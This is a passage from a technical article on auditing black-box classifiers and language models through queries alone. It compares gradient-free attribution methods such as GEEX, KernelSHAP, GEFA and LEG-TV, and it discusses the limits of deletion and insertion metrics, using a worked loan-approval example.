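ξ = (x − x′) ⊙ (1/N) Σₖ f(x′ + αₖ(x − x′) + zₖ) zₖ/σ².

A single query gives a very poor estimate of the gradient at its own point. But where the model is roughly linear along a stretch of the path, the gradient barely changes, so all the queries on that stretch estimate the same gradient. Cai and Wunder prove that m queries scattered over such a stretch are as precise as m queries at a single point on it. The auditor can therefore sample the path at N points instead of s without losing precision.

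Because the noise does not depend on the input, an auditor can also generate the noise patterns, or masks, once and reuse them for every decision and every baseline. This reduces preparation but not the number of queries, since the model still has to process each new image with each mask. Reuse also makes it more useful to choose the masks carefully. Cai and Wunder use mirrored masks, a set that includes the negative of every mask. If both members of a pair are applied at the same point on the path, subtracting one output from the other cancels the part they share, as in a central difference, and removes much of the variance that makes the plain likelihood-ratio estimator inefficient.

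### What completeness guarantees

Cai and Wunder prove that GEEX, like integrated gradients, satisfies completeness, meaning that its attributions add up to the change in output between baseline and input. For GEEX, this holds only in the limit of many queries.

A rough calculation shows how far from the limit an auditor may be. Suppose the auditor has a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, which has 268,203 values, and makes 5,000 queries in mirrored pairs with noise of 0.3. If the two outputs of a pair typically differ by 0.2 and each value differs from its baseline by 0.05, the sum of all the attributions has a standard error of about 0.17, when the total it should match is at most 1. Reducing this error to 0.01 would take about 1.5 million queries. The standard error of each attribution is about 0.0003, and the average attribution is at most 0.000004, so the estimate for any one value is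 almost entirely noise, and an auditor can only read patterns that extend over many pixels.

All but one of the other properties that Cai and Wunder prove have the same limitation. For example, integrated gradients gives exactly zero to a feature that the model ignores, while GEEX gives it a random number that shrinks as the number of queries increases. The exception is implementation invariance, which requires that two models with identical outputs get identical explanations. A method that uses only outputs satisfies it automatically.

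There is a further problem that more queries do not solve. The estimator's average is the smoothed gradient, so with a fixed amount of noise the attributions converge to the difference in the *averaged* output between input and baseline. For Ben, with a baseline of zero income and zero debt, the actual difference in probability is 0.729. With noise of $10,000 in each feature, the GEEX attributions would converge to a total of 0.686. (Some of the queries would also describe applicants with negative income, which a real lender's API might reject.)

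Cai and Wunder give a proof in their appendix that the estimator converges to the actual gradient, but the result is true only for some functions. For f(x) = x³, the true gradient is 3x², and the estimator's average is 3x² + 3σ². The extra term disappears as σ goes to zero, but noise that small brings back the problems of variance and rounding.

### Results at 5,000 queries

Cai and Wunder tested GEEX on a simple convolutional network, using the small greyscale images of handwritten digits in MNIST and of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. They also tested it on the much larger Inception V3, using ImageNet photographs. The baseline was a black image for the small images and a blurred copy of the original for the photographs.

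The GEEX paper compared its method with SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which used exact gradients, and with LIME and RISE, which had the same 5,000 queries as GEEX. It also compared GEEX with the estimated gradient at the image itself, without a path. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, hides random parts of the image and rates each pixel by how high the output tends to be when that pixel is visible.

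The measure was a deletion score, the average proportional fall in the model's confidence as pixels are deleted in order of claimed importance. A higher score is better. In the table, "Baseline" means the test replaced each deleted pixel with its baseline value, and "Gaussian" means it used a random value.

| Test | Random order | LIME | RISE | Estimated gradient | GEEX | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
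|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, baseline | 0.3085 | 0.8653 | 0.9101 | 0.8833 | 0.9466 | 0.8838 | 0.9434 |
| MNIST, Gaussian | 0.3695 | 0.8692 | 0.8896 | 0.8519 | 0.9486 | 0.8452 | 0.9415 |
| Fashion-MNIST, baseline | 0.3567 | 0.8167 | 0.8931 | 0.8379 | 0.9350 | 0.8399 | 0.9275 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian | 0.4293 | 0.8085 | 0.8708 | 0.8341 | 0.9362 | 0.8341 | 0.9219 |
| ImageNet, baseline | 0.4003 | 0.6928 | 0.7659 | 0.3806 | 0.7952 | 0.3781 | 0.8805 |
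| ImageNet, Gaussian | 0.7434 | 0.8837 | 0.8699 | 0.7289 | 0.9058 | 0.8557 | 0.9155 |

GEEX beat the other query-only methods in every test. It also did slightly better than integrated gradients on the small images, by 0.003 on MNIST with baseline replacement, but did worse on ImageNet.

The number of queries per feature explains most of this pattern. A 28 × 28 image has 784 features, so 5,000 queries provide about 6.4 per feature. The same number provides only about 0.02 per feature for an Inception image. For a linear function, the formula for Gaussian directions predicts a cosine similarity of about 0.93 for the smaller image and 0.14 for the Inception image. The deletion scores fall much less. On ImageNet, GEEX still achieves 82 per cent of integrated gradients' lead over random order with baseline replacement, and 94 per cent with Gaussian replacement. As Cai and Wunder increased the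 number of queries, GEEX's score approached that of integrated gradients.

Cai and Wunder attribute GEEX's advantage over integrated gradients on the small images to its merged average, which samples the path at thousands of points where integrated gradients uses relatively few. The noise may also help. Its standard deviation on these images was 1.0, which on the usual scale is the whole distance from black to white, so GEEX was estimating something much smoother than the exact gradients it was compared with. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) later found that adding noise to integrated gradients improved it even with exact gradients. On a test that adapts the model's final layer before evaluating the explanation, its score rose from 21.5 to 30.1 for one ImageNet network and from 3.3 to 30.1 for another. Plain integrated gradients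 is therefore a fairly weak baseline on some models, and a method can outperform it without recovering the gradient any more accurately.

In the ImageNet rows with baseline replacement, comparing the image with a baseline mattered far more than having access to the weights. SmoothGrad, which uses exact gradients, and the estimated gradient without a path both scored below random order. GEEX, which combines estimated gradients with a path, scored about twice as much as either.

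### Features that are present or absent

GEEX needs inputs to which noise can be added. An auditor can't meaningfully add 0.3 to a word or to a field whose value is "homeowner". For inputs like these, an auditor can instead remove features and see how the model's output changes. The standard way to divide credit for the output among the features is the Shapley value, from game theory.

Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present and some neutral value replaces the rest. Adding feature i to S changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), its marginal contribution. This depends on what is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the d features could arrive:

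φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers all sets S that leave out feature i.

Ben's case has two features, so it takes four queries. His probability of approval is 0.269 with neither income nor debt, 0.999 with income alone, 0.119 with debt alone, and 0.998 with both. Income raises the probability by 0.730 if it is added first and by 0.878 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.804. Debt's is −0.076. The two values add up to 0.729, as the integrated-gradients attributions of 0.833 and −0.104 did. Both methods are complete, but they divide the credit differently. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes the Shapley value as the only division that satisfies four requirements: the values add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal credit, irrelevant features get none, and the explanation of a sum of two models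 is the sum of their explanations.

Removing whole features changes the output a lot, so the rounding that makes finite differences unreliable has little effect here. With probabilities rounded to four decimals, Ben's Shapley values are still accurate to within 0.0001. The method also works when the lender returns only a label. If "approved" counts as 1 and "refused" as 0, income gets a Shapley value of 1 and debt gets 0, which is a crude but fair description of the decision.

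The number of queries is the obstacle. There are 2ᵈ sets of features, which is about a billion for 30 features, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected for the general case. Auditors therefore estimate them from a sample of sets. The usual tool is KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Like LIME, it switches features on and off at random and fits a linear model to the outputs. The difference is in the weights, which for a set of size |S| are

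(d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) |S| (d − |S|)],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts, Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all the sets with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values. Very small and very large sets count for the most. With ten features, a set of one has 70 times the weight of a set of five.

Later research has made the sampling more reliable. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, showed how to calculate the uncertainty of the estimates and detect when they have converged, so an auditor can report error bars and know when to stop querying. They also found that KernelSHAP's slight bias is worth accepting, because an unbiased version has much higher variance. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* introduces OddSHAP, which further reduces the number of queries. Any v is the sum of an odd part, which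 changes sign when present and absent features swap places, and an even part, which stays the same. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values, so OddSHAP fits only that part.

All of these estimates depend on what the auditor substitutes for an absent feature. By default, KernelSHAP takes values from a fixed reference, regardless of the features that remain. If debt and monthly payment are separate fields, this produces applicants who owe nothing and pay $900 a month. The model's probabilities for these applicants go into the explanation, even though the lender will never encounter them.

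### GEFA

Cai, Ardoin and Wunder (2025) combined the two approaches in *GEFA*, a successor to GEEX that estimates gradients in what they call a proxy space instead of in the input itself. GEFA therefore works with any type of input, including text and tables, and they show that its attributions are unbiased estimates of the Shapley values.

Shapley values are defined without derivatives, but integrated gradients can produce them when applied to probabilities instead of pixel values. Suppose that each feature is present with probability α, independently of the others, and consider the average output over the resulting random sets. Each feature is either present or absent, but the average output varies smoothly with the features' probabilities, so it has a gradient. The rate at which the average rises with feature i's own probability is the average marginal contribution of feature i to a random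 set of the others. Averaging this rate along the path from α = 0 (every feature absent) to α = 1 (every feature present) gives the Shapley value exactly.

For Ben's income, the rate rises linearly from 0.730 at α = 0, where debt is always absent, to 0.878 at α = 1, where debt is always present. Its average is therefore 0.804, the same value as before.

An auditor can estimate these rates with the same device that GEEX uses for pixels. Draw a random α and then a random mask m for each query, with mᵢ = 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The simplest estimate is

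φᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σₖ v(mₖ) (mₖᵢ − αₖ) / [αₖ(1 − αₖ)].

Each reply v(mₖ) contributes to the attribution of every feature. In a traditional estimator, the auditor subtracts one reply from another to get a marginal contribution, which informs the attribution of only one feature. Cai and colleagues argue that this wastes information, and they report better explanations from GEFA than from traditional sampling in a variety of settings. In the simple formula above, the weights become very large when α is close to 0 or 1, so anyone using it would have to control the resulting variance.

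GEFA recovers Shapley values, which are useful for an audit but are not the input gradient. Ana's gradient shows that another thousand dollars of income would raise her chance of approval by 0.0125. Her Shapley values show how much her whole income contributed compared with having none. An auditor needs the gradient to check whether a lender reacts to small differences between applicants, but probably needs the Shapley values to explain a refusal.

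### Reducing the number of unknowns

The remaining way to save queries is to assume that the gradient has a simple structure, which leaves the auditor fewer numbers to find. Each such assumption rules out some kinds of detail, so the explanation will omit them even if they are present in the model.

**Grouping pixels.** An auditor can divide a 224 × 224 colour image into patches of 8 × 8 pixels and change each patch as a unit. There are 784 patches, so forward differences take 785 queries instead of 150,529. LIME similarly groups pixels into superpixels, which are irregular patches of adjacent pixels with similar colours.

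The auditor then learns only the sum of the rates within each patch. If a classifier responds to an edge, its rates may be positive on one side and negative on the other, so that brightening the whole patch leaves the output unchanged and the patch appears irrelevant. The grouped estimate captures nearly all of the gradient if the model's rates hardly vary within a patch. If they vary at random, even a perfect measurement of all 784 patches captures about half a per cent of the gradient's squared length, for a cosine similarity of 0.07. Cai and Wunder also point out that the borders of superpixels run along the edges in the picture, so an edge that matters to the model is divided between two groups.

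RISE avoids hard borders by drawing its masks on a coarse grid and enlarging them smoothly to image size. The masks can then cover a shape wherever it lies, but they cannot isolate anything much smaller than a grid cell. In Cai and Wunder's examples, RISE highlighted blurry areas, while GEEX and integrated gradients showed the texture of a school bus's grille.

For the ImageNet tests, Cai and Wunder slightly blurred each GEEX mask, with a standard deviation of 0.7 pixels. Neighbouring pixels then tend to change together, so a mask is more likely to disturb a whole local feature and visibly change the output. They acknowledge that this breaks the assumption of independent noise and sacrifices some correctness for usefulness.

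If the formula keeps the weights z/σ², which suit independent noise, its average is the smoothed gradient blurred twice, apart from a change of scale. With this filter, the double blur spreads each value over a radius of about one pixel. Thin lines and rapid alternations fade, and the attributions may no longer add up to the change in output. An auditor could correct the weights for the correlation between neighbouring pixels, but the correction would amplify the noise in the same fine detail that the blur had suppressed.

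**Assuming that few features matter.** "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, recommends selecting a limited number of important features and fitting the linear model to those alone. This works well when a handful of features determine the decision. It is risky in an audit for discrimination, because a lender's model might infer ethnicity from a dozen weak signals, such as postcode, employer and type of phone. Each signal could fall below the cut-off even if their combined effect is large.

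**Assuming that the important pixels form regions.** For images, Luo, Barut and Jin (2021), in *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, assume instead that the map of rates has few jumps between neighbouring pixels. They fit a linear function to the model around the image and call the best fit the linearly estimated gradient, or LEG. Their method, LEG-TV, then chooses the map with the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels among those that match the model's outputs within a set tolerance. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and a 28 × 28 map takes under three seconds on an ordinary computer.

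If the true map has s jumps and p pixels, the number of queries provably needs to grow only like s√p, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without the assumption, it grows like p. The assumption therefore helps when there are fewer than about √p jumps, which is 224 for one colour channel of a 224 × 224 image. A uniform square of 30 × 30 pixels has 120 jumps along its border, so s√p is about 27,000, compared with 50,000 pixels. The advantage disappears once the square is more than 56 pixels wide. Whiskers, fur and lettering have far more jumps for their size, and the method tends to smooth these details away. The theorem also leaves the map's average level undetermined, so the auditor has to estimate it separately.

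Luo and colleagues designed noise to go with the assumption. It brightens and darkens whole blocks of the image with sharp borders between them, which makes the edges of an important region easier to find. But changing the noise changes the neighbourhood over which the method fits the linear function, so it changes both the quantity the auditor is estimating and the speed of the estimate.

The tests used 500 ImageNet photographs and the network VGG-19, with 6,000 queries allowed per explanation. LEG and LEG-TV worked on patches of 8 × 8 pixels, which gives 7.7 queries per patch, slightly more than GEEX had per pixel on MNIST. Each test measured how much of the image must be covered, starting with the parts the explanation ranks as most important, before the model changes its answer. A smaller share is better. With black covering, LEG-TV needed 5.6 per cent, KernelSHAP 5.9, LEG 6.2 and LIME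 11.1. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from inside the network, needed 8.6 per cent. With the image's average colour as the covering, KernelSHAP was clearly ahead at 7.4 per cent, and LEG-TV needed 11.6.

LEG-TV and LEG were within the margin of error of each other in all four versions of the test. At this number of queries per patch, most of the benefit seems to have come from the grouping, and the assumption about jumps added little that the test could detect. KernelSHAP's results varied greatly with how Luo and colleagues divided the image into superpixels, a choice an auditor has to make without knowing the right answer.

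A method biased toward tidy regions might draw them regardless of the model. Luo and colleagues checked for this by replacing VGG-19's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first. The maps lost their structure after the first step or two and ended up blank or as random specks, as they should when the model has no learned weights left.

They also suggest that a developer who doesn't want to hand out large numbers of predictions could run the noisy copies itself. With each prediction, it would return the sum of the noise patterns, each multiplied by the change in output it caused. An auditor can compute the whole explanation from this sum, but would have to trust the developer to have run the right model on the right noise.

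*Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* (Kim et al., 2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to tie the estimated gradient to the set of realistic images. Realistic images vary in far fewer ways than arbitrary grids of pixels, so there is less to estimate. Kim et al. report state-of-the-art results for attribution and for generating counterfactuals, which are altered images that would have received a different answer. However, the auditor loses information about unrealistic changes, including many of the small, meaningless-looking patterns that make a classifier fail.

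Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2025), in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, train a separate model, FEX, to produce the explanations, so the auditor does not have to query the audited model extensively for every decision. This suits an auditor with thousands of similar decisions to explain. But each explanation is a prediction based on other cases, and it is least reliable for an unusual applicant whom the audited model has treated in an unusual way.

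## When a good explanation score hides an inaccurate gradient

A query-only method can be "as good as white-box" in two senses. Its estimated gradient can be close to the true one, as measured by cosine similarity, or its explanations can score as well as white-box explanations on a test such as deletion. Cai and Wunder used the phrase for GEEX based on its deletion scores. Zhang and colleagues measured both for their likelihood-ratio method and got sharply conflicting results.

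### High scores and low similarity

Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their classifiers labelled correctly. For each photograph they made four kinds of map, using the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, the variance of the gradient across noisy copies, and integrated gradients. They made every map twice, once with exact gradients from backpropagation and once with gradients estimated from queries.

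They then ran two tests. Deletion works as in the GEEX tests, except that a lower score is better, because the score follows the probability that remains. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the pixels in order of claimed importance, and a higher score is better. These are the results for the network ResNet-18:

| Map | Deletion, exact | Deletion, estimated | Insertion, exact | Insertion, estimated |
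|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 15.7 | 15.4 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 13.9 | 12.4 | 60.9 | 61.3 |
| Gradient variance | 12.1 | 11.2 | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.9 | 10.3 | 62.2 | 64.8 |

The estimated gradients also did better on the other three networks, with the better score in all 32 comparisons. Many of the differences are under one point, and Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error.

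In a separate experiment, they compared the estimated gradient with the exact one:

| Noisy copies | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 0.078 |
| 10,000 | 0.114 |
| 100,000 | 0.205 |

The square of the cosine similarity is the share of the estimate's squared length that lies along the true gradient. That share is 1.3 per cent at 10,000 copies and 4.2 per cent at 100,000. These are poor estimates by the usual standard of gradient accuracy.

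However, the similarities in this table describe the gradient at a single point, estimated with noise over the whole image, whereas the maps that won the tests used noise in blocks. Integrated gradients also averaged over 50 points, which takes at least 50,000 queries per image at the default of 1,000 copies per point. RISE, the query-only competitor, had 8,000 queries and scored 13.3 on deletion and 60.3 on insertion. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how closely their estimated integrated gradients matched the exact ones. The averaging probably made the match better than 0.078, but these results don't show by how much.

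### The gain from noise in blocks

Adding noise only inside a random rectangle raised the similarity considerably, to 0.148 when the rectangle covered half the image and 0.385 when it covered a tenth. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many queries these results took. In their text, they give the largest improvement as 10.7 percentage points, but in their tables, 0.385 is 27.1 points above the result for 10,000 copies without rectangles and 30.7 above the result for 1,000. The 10.7 may be a misprint for 30.7, since 1,000 copies is the default in the appendix.

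Small blocks need more queries to give each pixel the same number of noisy copies. The similarity expected from N random directions also has a ceiling of about √(N/d), so reaching 0.385 on a 224 × 224 colour image takes at least 22,000 queries. The ceiling is 0.08 with 1,000 queries and 0.24 with 1,000 for each of nine blocks. The similarity reported for 10 copies, 0.026, is three times its ceiling, so the measurements may not have followed the described set-up exactly, and an auditor should not use the 0.385 figure to plan how many queries to make.

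Part of the gain may come from the noisy copies staying closer to the original image, rather than from any change in variance. A noise vector that covers a tenth of the pixels is only about a third as long as one that covers all of them. The estimate therefore averages the gradient over a smaller neighbourhood and should come closer to the gradient at the image itself.

### Why an inaccurate estimate can score well

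A low cosine similarity can reflect both sampling error and a difference in target, because the likelihood-ratio estimate converges to the smoothed gradient, not the gradient at the image. Zhang and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, which on the usual ImageNet scale is more than a fifth of the range from black to white. With noise that large, a deep network's smoothed gradient can point in quite a different direction from its gradient at the image, so the similarity might stay well below 1 even with unlimited queries.

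Smoothing can also improve the score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the noise in their estimates suppresses erratic detail in the gradient. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues later found that adding noise improved integrated gradients even when the gradients were exact, which fits this explanation. A fairer comparison would have given the white-box version of integrated gradients the same smoothing. Without it, we can't tell whether the query-only version had any advantage besides noise, which a developer could add to the white-box version just as easily.

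An auditor without access to the weights can separate sampling error from smoothing error by splitting the queries in half and computing a gradient estimate from each half. The sampling errors in the two halves are independent, so the cosine similarity between the estimates is roughly the square of each one's similarity to the smoothed gradient. If the two estimates have a similarity of 0.04, each has a similarity of about 0.2 to the smoothed gradient. This check needs no extra queries, but it does not measure how far the smoothed gradient is from the exact one.

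The scores are also robust to sampling error, because deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. Suppose that only 5 per cent of the pixels in a 224 × 224 image matter, all equally, and that random error has reduced the estimated map's similarity to 0.2. The top 5 per cent of the estimated ranking would still contain about 21 per cent of the pixels that matter, four times as many as a random ranking. Removing a fifth of an object's pixels may be enough to stop a classifier from recognising it. If the important pixels form a solid region, averaging the map over squares of 7 × 7 pixels would raise its similarity to about 0.8. An estimate whose individual values are nearly all noise can therefore still show much of where the model is sensitive.

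### What deletion and insertion reward

Deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They proved that this happens even for linear models. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input are optimal when the test replaces features with zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when it adds uniform noise.

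In the loan model, for example, Ana earns $40,000 and owes $10,000, and her raw score is 0. Setting her income to zero lowers the score to −2, while setting her debt to zero raises it to 1, so a deletion test with zeros favours an explanation that puts income first. Adding a random amount between $0 and $1,000 to her income raises the score by 0.025 on average, while adding it to her debt lowers the score by 0.05, so a test with this noise favours an explanation that puts debt first. Both explanations are correct about the model, but the first ranks inputs by the effect of setting them to zero and the second by their effect per dollar. The test's replacement rule determines which one scores higher.

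Picard and colleagues found that images unlike the training data are mainly a problem for insertion. Insertion gave more stable rankings, but 80 per cent of its score came from images far outside the normal range, because it starts from an empty image. Deletion got 80 per cent of its score while the images were still fairly normal. This weakens a common objection to deletion, that a fall in confidence may reflect the strangeness of the image rather than the loss of information. Among the replacements they tested, those that removed information well also made the images stranger. To address this, they propose a replacement image that produces zero activation in the model's penultimate layer, but an auditor with only query access cannot construct one because that requires seeing the activations.

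A high score does not guarantee a sensible explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution that can outscore leading methods on existing metrics. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) reports that saliency maps from a network with completely random weights still did slightly better on the deletion metric than random maps, which suggests that part of the score comes from the architecture alone. Researchers have tried to avoid unnatural images by retraining the model on masked data, but *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) points out that the shape of a mask can then reveal the class. Retraining also requires resources that outside auditors rarely have. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) considers these metrics too unreliable to rank attribution methods.

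Given these criticisms, the ResNet-18 deletion scores, 10.3 for the estimated map and 11.9 for the exact one, are poor evidence that the estimated map is better. Reversed scores would have been equally poor evidence that it was worse.

### Checks with randomised weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks to catch maps that do not depend on what the model has learned. One replaces the model's weights with random numbers, as Luo and colleagues did. The other, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) explains, compares maps from the trained model with maps from a model trained on shuffled labels. The maps should change a lot in both cases. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which use the network's internals, failed the checks despite good scores on other metrics. So white-box access alone does not protect an auditor from a misleading map.

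Researchers still use the check with random weights. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to the last three fully connected layers of VGG16, but treats it as a complementary diagnostic because other researchers have found flaws in randomising from the top layer down. A map that passes depends on the weights, but it may describe that dependence incorrectly.

An outside auditor cannot randomise the weights of a model behind an API, but can shuffle the model's outputs among the noisy copies and recompute the map without new queries. Shuffling breaks any connection between the noise and the outputs, so any shape that remains must come from the method, such as its blurring or choice of superpixels. The shuffled map also shows how large an attribution can become by chance.

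### Limits that exact gradients share

Other criticisms apply even to attributions computed without error. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, it proves that these methods cannot guarantee that a user will do better than random guessing at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output depends on the feature at all near the input.

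The difficulty comes from measuring attributions against a baseline. A lender's model might raise the probability of approval as income grows to $50,000 and lower it slowly after that. Suppose an applicant with $60,000 has a probability of 0.6, compared with 0.1 at the baseline of no income. If income is the only feature, completeness forces its attribution to be +0.5, even though another thousand dollars would lower the applicant's probability of approval. The theorem generalises this by showing that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, a sufficiently flexible class contains a model that has both.

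Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The theorem is about a whole class of models, so attributions could still work on particular ones, but these experiments give little reason to expect that for image classifiers.

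Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the plain gradient does answer such questions for a small enough change, though how small depends on the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could still be. If the auditor knows only that the model is differentiable, the exact gradient at one point is not informative, because a tiny wiggle in the function could produce any gradient there without changing the output elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if the auditor also knows that the function has low slopes and curvature, or that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood.

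This is a reason to prefer the smoothed gradient for some audits, even when the exact one is available. The smoothed gradient depends on the model's behaviour across a region, which is usually closer to what an auditor wants to know. But an average over a region does not guarantee similar behaviour at every point in it, so the smoothed gradient does not meet Günther and colleagues' condition.

Attributions can also change when the developer retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every feature). In their credit example, either income or the debt-to-income ratio can rank as the most important feature, depending on the random seed the lender uses in retraining. They found this instability in 68 per cent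 of 77 public datasets. Their remedy is to average over at least 25 retrained models and report ties, but an outside auditor cannot retrain the model. An auditor can still describe the deployed model correctly, but should not present the order of two correlated features as a lasting fact about the lender's policy.

Two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces the disagreement to choices such as the reference input and the noise distribution, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For a query-only explanation, the auditor should also report the number of queries and how closely the explanations computed from each half of the queries agree, because readers otherwise can't tell a difference in method from sampling error.

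### Which audit questions need an accurate gradient

A rough ranking is enough when the auditor uses it only to choose what to test next. If a map highlights a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, the auditor can cover the watermark and see whether the diagnosis changes. The conclusion then depends on the second test, and an error in the map wastes some queries or makes the auditor miss a lead.

Searching for inputs that fool a model works the same way, since one query confirms each success. Zhang and colleagues used estimated gradients to attack Google's Vision API, with access only to its labels and a limit of 10,000 queries. At the largest permitted change, they fooled it on 41 of 50 images, compared with 32 for the best competing method. Inaccurate estimates were enough because any direction with a positive similarity to the gradient makes some progress.

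An auditor can answer a question about one named feature without a ranking or the full gradient. To find out how a lender's model responds to another thousand dollars of income, the auditor changes only the income and compares the replies before and after. This takes two queries, however many other features there are. Interactions between features make the task harder. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that testing whether a model reacts to any combination of small changes in 10 features takes roughly 20,000 queries for over 90 per cent sensitivity, if the model's slope is at most 1. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

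Accuracy becomes essential when the auditor wants to draw a conclusion from the gradient itself:

- **Ruling out an influence.** A feature can rank low because the model ignores it or because sampling error hid it. The second possibility is serious when a model infers ethnicity from many weak signals.
- **Measuring worst-case sensitivity.** The length of the gradient is the steepest slope at the input. Moving along an estimate with a similarity of 0.2 reveals only a fifth of that slope, so the model looks five times more robust to small changes than it is.
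- **Comparing two versions of a model.** Two independent estimates of the *same* gradient, each with a similarity of 0.2, have a similarity of only 0.04 to each other. The auditor could not tell an important update from no update.

Checking a gradient that the developer supplies takes far fewer queries than recovering one. The auditor makes small changes to the input in random directions and compares each change in output with the change the supplied gradient predicts. About 100 directions are enough to estimate the squared length of the gradient's error to within roughly 14 per cent, regardless of the number of features, provided that the outputs are precise and the model is nearly linear over each step.

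But the auditor has to be able to choose the queries. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied auditors who see only randomly drawn cases with the provider's decisions and explanations. These auditors have to wait for cases to fall inside the region that an explanation covers. In one of their examples, any reasonably accurate linear explanation covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. They conclude that these auditors need more access to the model. For this check, permission to submit chosen inputs near the case in question may be enough extra access.

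## Language models behind an API

The methods that recover gradients for pixels and loan fields need small changes to the input and a number back from each query. A language model's API accepts only whole tokens, so an auditor can't make arbitrarily small changes to a prompt. The API also often returns only text, which can differ each time the auditor sends the same prompt.

### Text has no small changes

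Suppose a lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application as a paragraph and answers "approve" or "refuse". Ana's application includes the sentence "I work as a nurse." An auditor with the weights can compute the gradient of the approval probability with respect to the embedding of "nurse", a vector that might have 4,096 numbers. An auditor with only API access can only swap the word for another, such as "teacher".

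If the model were linear between the two words, the swap would measure the gradient in one direction:

f(teacher) − f(nurse) ≈ ∇f · (e_teacher − e_nurse),

where e is a word's embedding and ∇f is the gradient at that position in the prompt. Every other word in the vocabulary would supply another equation. Vocabularies often have more tokens than an embedding has entries, so in principle the auditor could solve for the whole gradient. In practice, the jumps between words are large, and a deep network is far from linear over them. The auditor doesn't know the embeddings either, and so can't tell which direction each jump took.

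Unlike an image classifier's behaviour, a language model's behaviour on text does not determine its input gradient, so more queries would not recover it. Suppose the developer doubles every embedding and adds a step that halves them again before the next layer. The model returns exactly the same text, but its gradient with respect to the embeddings is half as large. More generally, text queries test the model only at the embeddings of real tokens, and the output could change at any rate between those points. The auditor can instead measure the effect of replacing or removing pieces of the prompt. For many audits this is more useful than the gradient, since applicants submit text, such as "nurse" or "teacher", and cannot submit a point between two embeddings.

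An auditor allowed to add noise to the embeddings could use the usual estimators. *ZOO-Prune* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to speed up models that read both images and text. It adds noise to each image token, measures how much the output changes, and discards most of the tokens that have little effect. Done directly, this takes two forward passes for each random direction at each token, or 64,000 passes for 500 tokens and 64 directions. *ZOO-Prune* avoids this by perturbing and measuring only a small layer between the image encoder and the language model. On two datasets, the resulting token ranking correlated at about 0.5 with the ranking from the full image encoder. That was good enough for pruning, and one model kept 95.4 per cent of its performance after losing 94.4 per cent of its image tokens. However, the method requires grey-box access, and its scores measure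 the effect on that layer rather than on the model's answer.

### Random answers and missing probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the lender's API returns the log-probability of "approve", the auditor can treat it much like the output of an ordinary classifier. If the API returns only the word, the auditor has to estimate the probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often "approve" comes back.

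With n answers, the share of approvals has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability. For p = 0.5 and 100 answers, that is five percentage points. If the language model responded to income as the loan formula did, another $1,000 would raise Ana's probability from 0.5 to 0.5125. The auditor would need about 12,800 answers to each version of her application for this difference to be twice its standard error. With a $10,000 step, about 130 per version would be enough. Larger steps therefore reduce the effect of sampling noise, as they do with rounding.

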